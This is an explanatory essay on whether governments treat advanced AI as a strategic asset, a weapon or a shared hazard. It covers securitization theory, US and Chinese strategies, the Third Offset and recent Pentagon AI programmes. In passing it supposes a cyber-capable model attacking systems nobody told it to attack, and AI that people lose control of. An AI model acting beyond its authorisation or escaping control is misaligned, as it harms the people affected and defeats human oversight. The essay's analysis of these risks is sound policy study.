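# Strategic asset, weapon or catastrophic hazard: how governments frame advanced AI

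## What a policy frame is and what the three frames say

Governments fund advanced artificial intelligence (AI), restrict sales of the chips it depends on and negotiate with one another about it, but their officials disagree about what kind of thing it is. Some describe it as a source of economic and military advantage that their country must secure before a rival does (the asset frame). Others describe it as a weapon, or as a product that contains weapons, and want to control who has it (the weapon frame). A third group describes it as a hazard that, like a pandemic, could harm every state, including the one that built it (the hazard frame).

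An official who sees advanced AI as a strategic asset will usually want to build it faster, while one who sees it as a shared hazard may want to talk to a rival government. Many officials use two of the frames in the same speech. The debate is most visible in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, but Britain, China and diplomats at the United Nations have also taken part.

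Most of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary now. Developers train these models with computing power ("compute"), which comes from large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so governments can count them and block their sale, which they cannot easily do with ideas. AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that helps a bank find security flaws in its own software can help an army's hackers find the same flaws.

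### What a frame is

The standard definition of framing comes from the study of news. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular account of it. A full account defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In Entman's example, the Cold War frame in American news, journalists identified civil wars abroad as the problem and communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. Many texts include only one or two of these elements and leave the reader to supply the rest.

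What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or to try sanctions and probably attack later. Hardly anyone in authority argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so a real disagreement took place entirely within one frame. The same happens in AI policy, where two officials can argue for months over the size of a subsidy for chip factories while agreeing completely on why the country needs the factories.

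An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows that a frame is different from a belief about the facts. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. A second version described the same outcomes in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. The certain option meant that 400 people would die, and the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option this time.

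In the same way, two officials can accept the same estimate of what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is mainly an opportunity or mainly a danger. But estimates and frames are harder to separate in politics than in the experiment, because someone who expects AI progress to stall next year has little reason to adopt the hazard frame.

An analogy differs from a frame because the same comparison can serve more than one frame. The most common analogy is with nuclear weapons. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the bomb as a model of how to win. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the tasks people do. A year earlier the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had used nuclear war to show how much everyone could lose, listing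 the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) discusses both texts.

Nor is a frame mere rhetoric, if rhetoric means wording that a speaker picks to persuade and drops after the vote. Entman locates frames in the speaker's own thinking, in the text, in the audience and in the wider culture, and speakers often frame without noticing. A dry licensing rule can rest on the weapon frame without one colourful word. A reasonable test is whether money and rules follow the remedy. A minister who calls AI a danger to all humanity and then pays only for a faster national programme may have borrowed the words. (Or the minister may believe that the danger is smallest if the right country gets there first, which is a position people do hold.)

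### The three frames side by side

In AI policy, Entman's "problem" covers both what AI is and who is at risk from it. Together with the cause, the standard of judgement and the remedy, these give five questions to ask about any speech or strategy.

| Question | Asset frame | Weapon frame | Hazard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | A source of economic and military advantage | A means of attack, or a product that contains one | A technology that can cause disasters across borders |
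| Who is at risk? | The country that falls behind | Anyone a hostile user could attack | Every state, including the builder |
| From whom or what? | A rival state that gets ahead | Hostile states, terrorists and criminals who obtain it | Accidents, misuse, and AI systems that people cannot readily stop |
| What counts as success? | A lead that lasts | Dangerous capabilities in few hands and under firm rules | A lower chance of disaster for everyone |
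| What is the typical policy? | Investment, quick military adoption, limits on rivals' access to chips | Licences, secrecy, vetted users, arms control | Shared safety tests, warnings between governments, agreed limits |

The asset and weapon frames differ in what officials worry about, though readers confuse these two most often because a military advantage sounds like a weapon. Under the asset frame, officials worry about their country's position relative to its rivals, so a terrorist group with a model two years out of date hardly matters. Under the weapon frame, that group may be their main concern, even if the country's lead is secure.

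In a hypothetical case that illustrates the table, a laboratory tells its government that a new model finds and exploits software flaws better than the laboratory's experts do.

An official who thinks in terms of assets welcomes the model but wants to use it quickly, because a rival laboratory may catch up by the summer. This official would give it to the country's cyber forces this month and to its banks and power companies soon after. A colleague who thinks in terms of weapons first asks who can use the model now, who has checked them, and whether the laboratory planned to publish it. This colleague wants a licence system and a delay. Someone who thinks in terms of hazards notices that hospitals and electricity grids in most countries run the same software, that other laboratories will probably build similar models, and that the model might attack systems nobody told it to attack. This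 person would start with more testing, a large repair effort and a warning to other governments.

Officials who hold any of the three frames could sign the same order to guard the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) against theft. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that an American rule meant to keep weights from China would also keep them from terrorists, and so protect countries that had no part in the rivalry. The officials would disagree if the model found a serious flaw in software used by both the rival's power stations and the home country's hospitals. One would want to keep the flaw for use against the rival. Another would want only a small circle to know about it, and the third would want to tell the manufacturer at once, even though the rival would then repair its power stations too.

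New facts may not settle this disagreement. If the rival turns out to have an equally good model, the first official will want to move faster, the second may propose restrictions on both countries, and the third will say the two governments have even more reason to talk.

### When an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in a 1998 book, but Wæver had already set out the central idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argued that saying "security" is an act, like making a promise or a bet. A state representative who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary.

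E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses President François Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015 as an example. Hollande, a speaker with the authority to make such a claim, declared that France was at war. He described France as a country of liberty that needed protection from "an army of jihadists". He called the destruction of the Islamic State group a necessity, which left no room for waiting, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. An issue becomes securitized only if the audience accepts the speaker's claim. Otherwise, the speaker has only made an attempt, which scholars call a securitizing move.

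The audience is also the weakest part of the theory. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* reports that scholars have no agreed way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim that something is a security threat, and that there may be several audiences with different powers. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war. Floyd notes that scholars also disagree about whether a case without emergency measures should count as securitization. Wæver worries that those in power can declare a security problem to take control of an issue, and that they are largely the judges of their own claim. The theory does not imply that the threat is imaginary.

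Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who studied 25 American texts, distinguish threat-based securitization, which identifies an enemy and calls for exceptional action, from risk-based securitization, which addresses conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which governments trade one good against another. They point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers of models above a certain threshold report on their training and test results, much as regulators expect of aircraft and medicine makers. They think government control over every AI system above some level of capability would probably require securitization first.

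The same frame can come with different degrees of alarm. The asset frame can support a research grant or a new Manhattan Project, and the hazard frame can support a reporting rule or worldwide surveillance of laboratories. Scholars use the term "macrosecuritization" when the thing to be protected is humanity as a whole.

### What the three frames miss

E-IR lists five sectors in which scholars look for security threats: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. The three frames cover the military sector well and the others only partly. The asset frame includes economic growth, but as a national total, so a country can "win" while many of its workers lose their jobs. Rights are left out because the table treats the state as either the protector or a victim, whereas a citizen under AI surveillance may need protection from the state. Data centres' use of electricity and water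 fits none of the columns, because the harm builds slowly, without an attacker or a single disaster.

Wæver gives a reason to hesitate before adding columns for all this. He argues that treating environmental damage as a security issue brings in ideas of threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which is not always an improvement. The same could be true of treating jobs as a security issue. The three frames describe an argument among defence and foreign-policy officials, and a labour ministry might do better to stay out of it.

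### A rival classification

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert predictions about AI into three groups. Believers in the *dominance doctrine* expect that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, will gain so large a lead that they could disarm their opponents with little loss to themselves. Believers in the *extinction doctrine* expect people to lose control of such a system, which would probably lead to human extinction or permanent powerlessness. The *replacement doctrine* is a looser family of views in which AI takes over some or most human work but states and economies remain recognisable.

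Two disagreements produce these camps. The first is over whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing order, which supporters of the replacement doctrine deny. The second is over whether AI's makers can keep it under control. The dominance and extinction camps disagree on this, though they largely agree on how fast and how far AI will advance.

The doctrines described by Amadori and colleagues overlap only partly with the three frames. Belief in the dominance doctrine is the strongest reason an official could have for adopting the asset frame. Extinction is the extreme case of the hazard frame, which also covers accidents and misuse that don't require superintelligence. No doctrine corresponds to the weapon frame. Amadori and colleagues list biological and cyber weapons mainly among the things the winner of a race would acquire, so their account barely covers a small group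 using a modest model to develop such weapons. But their replacement doctrine covers unemployment, concentrated wealth, mass manipulation and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a machine's decision, much of which the three frames omit.

Their scheme also distinguishes between motives for seeking a lead in AI that the asset frame groups together. One minister may want a national lead for the same reasons countries want a lead in cars or aircraft, and another because second place could mean subjugation. Both use the asset frame, but they will not accept the same risks to stay ahead.

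Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hold views from more than one doctrine. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, appears under all three. He has argued that democracies need better models than China, estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe (including from misuse and conflict), and written about a future in which AI does most jobs. The paper is also a work of advocacy that closes with a call for urgent international coordination. Its contact addresses belong to ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and the AI company Conjecture. This is no reason to reject the classification, which draws heavily on its subjects' own words.

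Predictions are hard to use for studying officials, though, because governments seldom publish forecasts of superintelligence. Governments do publish strategies, budgets and export rules, which usually contain answers to most of the five questions.

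## Advanced AI as a strategic asset

Officials who see advanced AI as a strategic asset measure their country against its rivals, so they think it can grow richer from AI and still fall behind if a rival grows richer faster.

Officials seldom set out the whole argument in one place, but a reconstruction from their strategies and speeches has four premises:

1. AI raises productivity and military power across many fields at once.
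2. The country in the lead gets a disproportionate share of the gains.
3. A country can keep its lead.
4. A rival's lead would be dangerous.

If AI were only useful, a government could wait and buy it from the best maker, as most countries do with airliners. Officials need the claim about the leader's share to explain why being early matters, and the claim about keeping a lead to explain why the expense won't be wasted. They need the claim about a dangerous rival to explain why a commercial ambition is a matter of national security.

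A "lead" in AI can mean having the best model, the most chips or the widest use, or setting the technical standards that other countries follow. A country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another.

### The frame in American documents

The Trump administration makes much of this argument in its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which lists five core foreign-policy interests. Four mainly concern regions of the world, and the fifth is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward". The administration also counts AI among the fields that will decide the future of military power, and it wants research spending to preserve the American advantage in them. It regards the economy as the foundation of the military, so in its view a profitable AI industry already contributes to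 defence.

In August 2026, the White House followed that strategy with a plan for the research behind it, the *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The plan treats leadership in science and technology as a security objective in itself, so officials don't have to show what a particular lead is for. The White House wants "competitive advantage" in military AI and autonomy, a more modest goal than the "clear technological superiority" it wants undersea and in space. The weaker phrase may reflect doubt that any lead in AI would last. The White House also concedes significant uncertainty about what some fast-moving technologies will mean for national security, and when.

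The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 identifies the rival most plainly. Presenting it to Congress, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also quotes the agencies' warning that other powers' progress is challenging American economic competitiveness and security advantages. The 2030 claim was already in the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition gives technology more prominence, with its own section for the first time, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a think-tank summary. Gabbard also told Congress that humans must remain in control of AI, a concern closer to the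 hazard frame.

Democrats have used the asset frame too. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), President Biden's national security adviser announced a memorandum on AI, placed it in an "age of strategic competition" and said the application of AI would define the future. Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls it outdated and burdensome, but makes a prediction similar to Sullivan's, that AI will be among the most transformative national security technologies in American history.

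### The same idea in Chinese documents

The Chinese State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) described AI as a strategic technology, a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic development. It called for China to build a "first-mover advantage". Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2030 target implies surpassing every other country, without naming a rival.

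The State Council justified all this by observing that other developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, so China had to take the initiative as well. American officials now reason the same way about China. The State Council also acknowledged how far behind China was in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it asked for early attention to the risks for jobs, privacy and social stability.

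Chinese leaders have since grown more confident. Their plan for 2026 to 2030, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, calls for seeking "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". It also calls for exploring routes to general AI and expanding "AI+", a programme to use AI across the economy and government. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States.

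### Broad gains, slow to arrive

The premise that AI adds to military power has some support. Gabbard reported that AI had influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts. This is evidence that militaries use AI, which is weaker than evidence that it gives them an advantage, and the practical problems are considerable. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner recall that in the Pentagon's early projects, algorithms failed where the data was dirtiest, the testing weakest and the stakes highest. They were writing in the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 security practitioners. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, adds that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut.

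The productivity case relies more on history. Economists class AI with electricity and telecommunications as a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry. Such technologies eventually raise growth. But *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, and that AI has not yet been shown to raise growth or to spread the benefits widely.

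The premise that advanced AI will bring gains across the board is still partly a forecast. It seems reasonable to sceptics and enthusiasts alike, but it leaves open which country will benefit most.

### Inventing AI and spreading it

The leader might get more than its share for several reasons. The first company with a good product wins customers, spends the revenue on its next product and gets others to adopt its standards. A leading country can also use other countries' dependence against them. The Bennett School accuses the United States of already using its control of global infrastructure to punish those who defy it. Believers in the dominance doctrine also think that nobody could catch up with the owner of the first superintelligence.

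In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the usual commercial reasoning that a country becomes a great power by dominating a new industry early and collecting most of the profits. He argues that general-purpose technologies strengthen a country only when many ordinary industries use them, which takes decades, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology best. To do that, a country needs what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

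Ding draws his cases from the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals. The United States was weaker in frontier science, but it trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, and it became the leading economic power. A century later Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, according to Ding, because computers spread further through the American economy.

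Ding accepts the aim of the asset frame but would spend the money differently. If he is right, a government should worry less about which laboratory currently has the best model and more about whether hospitals, mid-sized manufacturers and army supply depots have people who can use last year's models.

Current figures on adoption don't produce a clear winner. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of China specialists, Kendra Schaefer cites Chinese data that put the use of cloud computing at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Ben Murphy describes a stubborn gap between the state-funded researchers who make discoveries and the companies that could sell them. Both points suggest that China invents better than it spreads. But the American intelligence agencies credit China with adopting AI at scale, and The Cipher Brief reports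 from Stanford University's AI Index that the United States ranks only 24th in AI adoption, at 28 percent, while Singapore reaches 61. (Nobody expects Singapore to dominate the world, so the share of people using AI can't be the whole measure either.)

Ding's history may also be a poor guide to AI. AI could spread much faster than electricity did, because software runs on machines people already own, whereas factory owners had to rebuild around electric motors. A leader that refuses to sell its best models can slow their spread abroad, which makes invention and diffusion harder to separate. Anyone who expects AI systems to build better AI systems within months will reject the comparison with electricity altogether.

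### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the most advanced models. The Cipher Brief puts the gap for Chinese open models at three to six months and cites a broader Epoch estimate closer to seven months. These estimates cover different sets of models, so they needn't match. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also runs models it doesn't publish, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

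A short lead can last for years if the follower always stays four months behind. But many other people, including some the leader would never sell to, can then run a comparable system roughly four months after the leader does.

The Cipher Brief considers a lead of this size effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It gives no data on how long this takes, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose country A gets a new model four months before country B. If both armed forces need three years to put it into service, A keeps its four-month lead. If B's forces need only two years, B has the model in service eight months before A. Slow adoption therefore doesn't cancel the lead by itself, but a modest difference in adoption time can outweigh it.

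Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the same site that AI projects get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure places to run, clear authority and a connection to older systems that nobody designed for this pace. Armed forces that have solved these problems once may be able to replace models quickly, which would make a lead in models worth more. Some tasks, such as finding flaws in software, need little of this preparation, and a lead of a few months might be enough to do damage.

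A government can also try to keep its lead by holding rivals back, through protection against theft or limits on chip sales. This may lead rivals to use their resources more efficiently. Schaefer argues that American chip controls are pushing China to do more with its existing hardware, and that a more efficient computing network will benefit China whatever happens to the controls.

### What a rival's lead would threaten

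In its national security strategy, the White House rejects global domination for the United States but refuses to let any other nation become dominant enough to threaten American interests. The same strategy refers to "continued economic dominance and military superiority". Chinese officials could apply the same principle and conclude that they must prevent an American lead. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe.

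Whether a lead in AI is dangerous depends on who holds it and what they want. Few people in Washington would worry about a British lead, but a war with China is possible. Gabbard told Congress that China is building forces that could seize Taiwan if necessary, though the intelligence agencies think it would probably prefer to take the island peacefully. An official who expects such a war has a strong reason to care about even a modest military advantage. If an official expects only commercial competition, a Chinese lead would be costly, but "dangerous" seems too strong a word.

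Even if all four premises are true, a country shouldn't necessarily move as fast as it can, because haste may create its own dangers. Most of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable, and they favoured caution over speed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, but the respondents work in the field where one would expect the asset frame to be strongest.

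### The dispute over the word "race"

Politicians often reduce the argument to one word, "race", which critics say is misleading. A race has a finishing line and one winner, while many countries can gain from a general-purpose technology at once. The Bennett School suggests that people have confused companies with countries. The leading American and Chinese companies compete for market share in something close to a zero-sum game, where any gain is somebody else's loss, and people can easily assume the same of their governments.

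The school considers the metaphor harmful for middle powers, which it defines as all rich and middle-income countries except the United States and China, because it makes national AI policy look like a choice of sides. These countries depend on foreign chips, energy equipment, data and models, and the school wants each government to find its own vulnerabilities and reduce them through public purchasing, open-source models and competition law. Vietnam combines a national champion, research on Vietnamese-language models and foreign partnerships. Britain, by contrast, has named AI as a sector for growing British companies but has signalled that it will do less to enforce competition law against the dominant technology firms.

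This advice departs from the asset frame less than it seems to. A government that favours domestic suppliers and worries about foreign control is still seeking an advantage, or at least trying to avoid a disadvantage. The school mainly rejects the idea that only first place is worth having, which makes it useful to countries with no realistic chance of coming first.

Defenders of the word can reply that the rivals compete whatever anyone calls it. Economist Martin Chorzempa, writing in the DigiChina forum, finds that Chinese and American plans both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition. He counts 52 mentions of AI in China's new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one, and compares the new plan's military metaphors with the American goal of unchallenged technological dominance. China's cabinet was already seeking a first-mover advantage in 2017, before American chip controls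 began in 2022.

But the competition has changed since then. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, notes that the previous five-year plan, written before those controls, treated AI as part of ordinary modernisation. He finds that the new plan places more emphasis on security and control over critical technologies. The rivalry predates the controls, but they seem to have hardened it, and officials who think they are in a race have more reason to impose them.

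## The Third Offset Strategy and AI as military superiority

American defence officials began planning around AI in 2014 because China and Russia had acquired enough accurate long-range missiles to make it dangerous for American forces to approach a war near either country's borders. The officials proposed an offset strategy, which uses a technological lead to make up for an opponent's advantage in numbers or position. They called it the Third Offset because they counted two earlier American offset strategies.

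### The first two offsets

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in central Europe than the Western allies, and American reinforcements would have had to cross an ocean. James Hasik of the National Defense University writes in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that the Korean War had been expensive and the European allies were reluctant to rearm fully. President Eisenhower's administration therefore threatened to use nuclear weapons rather than match Soviet conventional forces. The Pentagon planned to give even battalion commanders a small nuclear missile, the Davy Crockett. By the 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal had caught up, and the threat was no longer believable because carrying it out could have led to a general nuclear war.

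In 1973 the Pentagon began a research programme to find an alternative, and settled on precision-guided conventional weapons. It also developed stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. A smaller army with these weapons could hope to destroy the later waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. By 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had concluded that such weapons could have battlefield effects close to those of nuclear weapons.

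Supporters of the Third Offset treated both episodes as proven successes. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study from the research organisation RAND, are more careful. The Soviet bloc never invaded, so nobody knows whether either offset would have stopped it. They add that the supporters knew how useful a good historical story was for winning over the Pentagon, and that people mostly applied the "offset" labels afterwards. (Harold Brown, the defence secretary of the late 1970s, did speak of an offset strategy at the time.)

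### Why the Pentagon turned to AI

Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset Strategy on 15 November 2014. AIP's *Defense Secretary Hagel Launches Defense Innovative Initiative* (2014) quotes his memorandum to senior staff, in which he promised ways to "sustain and advance our military superiority". His deputy, Robert Work, was the main author of the idea. Greg Grant, who worked for Work, recalled in an interview with Manea (2025) that the department was "strategically adrift" in 2014, after at least 12 years of war.

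Work explained his reasoning a year later in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). While the United States was fighting insurgents in the Middle East, China and Russia had been funding guided weapons as good as its own. American strategy depends on sending forces across oceans. In a war with either country, those forces would first have to get past missile volleys as dense and accurate as any they could fire themselves. They would then have to fight a well-equipped opponent near its own territory, under constant cyberattack and jamming. Work cited a recent example from eastern Ukraine, where commanders reported that Russian artillery hit them within minutes after they used a radio.

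People can't react fast enough to a cyberattack or to a missile arriving at six times the speed of sound, so Work wanted AI systems that could. He also relied on the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, which believed that AI and autonomy had reached a turning point, though he admitted that the board couldn't prove it. Its guess about AI now looks right, but a turning point in AI wouldn't necessarily benefit the United States more than China.

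Work named five elements, and gave examples of each:

1. Learning machines would handle tasks that are too fast for people. Israel's Iron Dome air defence system calculates where a rocket will land and holds its fire if the rocket is heading for empty ground. (That is mostly ballistics, so the example fits the label loosely.) American researchers were also working on aircraft that could learn to counter an unfamiliar enemy signal during a mission, instead of after the pilot came home.
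2. In human-machine collaboration, a computer helps a person decide. The helmet of an F-35 pilot shows a processed picture of everything the aircraft's sensors detect.
3. Assisted human operations would give soldiers wearable electronics, displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared them to the warning a car gives when it drifts out of its lane.
4. In human-machine combat teaming, crewed and uncrewed vehicles fight together, as the army's Apache helicopter does with the Gray Eagle drone.
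5. Networked semi-autonomous weapons would keep working under cyberattack and jamming. The Pentagon was modifying its Small Diameter Bomb to find its target without satellite navigation.

A network would connect all five. Work imagined seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new to a learning machine, which suggests a countermeasure. A human commander approves a change to the software, and the next seven missiles are harder to stop. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" inside the department that anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

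He wanted people to keep the decision to use lethal force, and the Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his assurance in 2016 that nobody was trying to build Skynet, the hostile machine of the *Terminator* films. He also thought people were the American advantage, and he expected authoritarian governments, which distrust their own soldiers, to prefer full automation. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) described American personnel as the one strength that China couldn't simply copy or steal. The favourite example was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and stronger machines.

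### Whether a commercial technology can offset anything

An offset lasts until the opponent can match it. Work said that American planners in the 1970s knew the Soviet Union couldn't follow them into advanced electronics. The Pentagon had also paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, according to CNA, another defence research organisation. By 2014 most innovation came from companies, many of them in Silicon Valley and not especially interested in military customers. Work said that advances in AI would be "available to everybody".

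Hasik's main objection was that China and Russia were no longer closed economies and could buy or study the same commercial products as the Americans, so he saw no clear reason to expect a lasting American advantage in AI. He also questioned whether AI made up for China's and Russia's advantages of numbers and distance. Swarms of drones launched from long-range aircraft might help, but he saw practical limits short of keeping armed robots on permanent watch in Eastern Europe and the western Pacific. Hasik preferred areas where the United States was already ahead and others would struggle to follow, such as stealth. He also favoured cheap changes to existing weapons, such as the Pentagon's then-recent modification of the SM-6, an air defence missile, so that it could also sink ships.

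A new technology can hurt the country that introduces it. Hasik recalls that when Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, which gave Germany some hope of catching up. The United States could be in a similar position because it has more aircraft carriers and advanced fighters than any other country, and so has the most to lose if cheap autonomous weapons make them easier to destroy.

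Work argued that a military can gain an advantage from technology its rivals also have. He pointed to the years between the world wars, when every major army could get tanks, radios and aircraft. The Germans gained their advantage by combining them in a new way of fighting, blitzkrieg, and by training officers to use it. On this view, the lead comes from organisation and concepts of operation, meaning plans for how units will fight with the new equipment. Other countries can buy the same software without being able to use it as well. In an interview published as the Department of War's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work called the advantage "temporal", meaning that it wouldn't be permanent, and said that rivals who copied the United States quickly didn't worry him as long as they remained followers.

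This resembles Jeffrey Ding's argument that spreading a technology well matters more than inventing it first. In 2026 Aaron Estes similarly told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems.

Work explained persuasively where an advantage would come from, but not why the United States should be the one to have it. Rivals can copy organisation as well as technology, though usually more slowly. Germany's opponents also learned to fight with tanks and aircraft, and Germany lost the war. Work said only that American personnel were better at the start of the competition, and refused to promise that they would remain better throughout. Hasik also doubted that the Pentagon was following its own advice. It had created new offices to find technology, but he saw little effort going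 into doctrine or how to reorganise units.

The best evidence that commercial technology can offset a military disadvantage comes from Ukraine, which had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia and turned to inexpensive drones. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties. The Ukrainians succeeded by continually changing their drones and tactics, which supports Work's point about adaptation. Their success is less encouraging for the original plan, because it was the weaker country that used cheap technology to offset a stronger opponent. Russia also responded with large numbers of drones. People still fly many of these drones by remote control, so the casualty figure reflects the effect of cheap drones more than that of AI.

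If "offset" means a lead that an opponent can't match for decades, AI probably won't provide one by itself. It could still give an advantage to armed forces that keep adapting faster than their rivals, though that is more demanding and less reassuring than a lasting lead.

### The programmes that followed

The name soon fell out of use. The Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* noted that Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, didn't use it. But Mattis kept Work on for several months and continued to seek closer ties with technology companies. Gentile and colleagues, who finished their research in 2020, thought it was too early to say whether the strategy had offset Chinese or Russian strength. They judged it a success in changing how the Pentagon thought, because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas, though that is better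 evidence of Work's influence than of military strength.

In April 2017, shortly before he left office, Work set up Project Maven to sort video from surveillance drones, which had become too much for human analysts to watch. Google helped, but after its employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew the contract. Maven continued and grew into a system that supports strikes. In court filings that became public in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the military used it with a government version of the Grok model in that year's war with Iran. He said AI had supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The figure shows that the military relies on such systems in war, but not how many of the targets were correct or how many it would have struck without AI.

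The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in 2018, had a broader job. It was supposed to coordinate AI projects across the armed services, build a shared cloud platform and write ethical guidelines, according to the website Artificial Weapons. In 2022 the Pentagon merged it with other offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley now runs. The results of coordination are hard to measure. But Congress recently ordered the Pentagon's chief digital officer to build a department-wide framework for assessing and buying AI, which suggests earlier efforts hadn't produced an adequate one.

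Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023. The Pentagon wanted to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in numbers. By the August 2025 deadline, it had received hundreds, according to press reports. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group then took over the work.

Of these programmes, Maven seems to have progressed furthest. It started with one group of analysts who had an obvious problem, which may have helped it more than a larger budget would have.

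### From an offset to dominance

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense. The Department of War (2026) memorandum carries the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance", a more ambitious goal than Work's temporary lead. To build an "AI-first" force, Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", wider access to the department's data and more computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One of the projects, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to the department's three million personnel.

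Under Hegseth's strategy, a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless it is written into law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. Work also wanted speed, but he planned to spend first on wargames and experiments to test whether his five elements worked.

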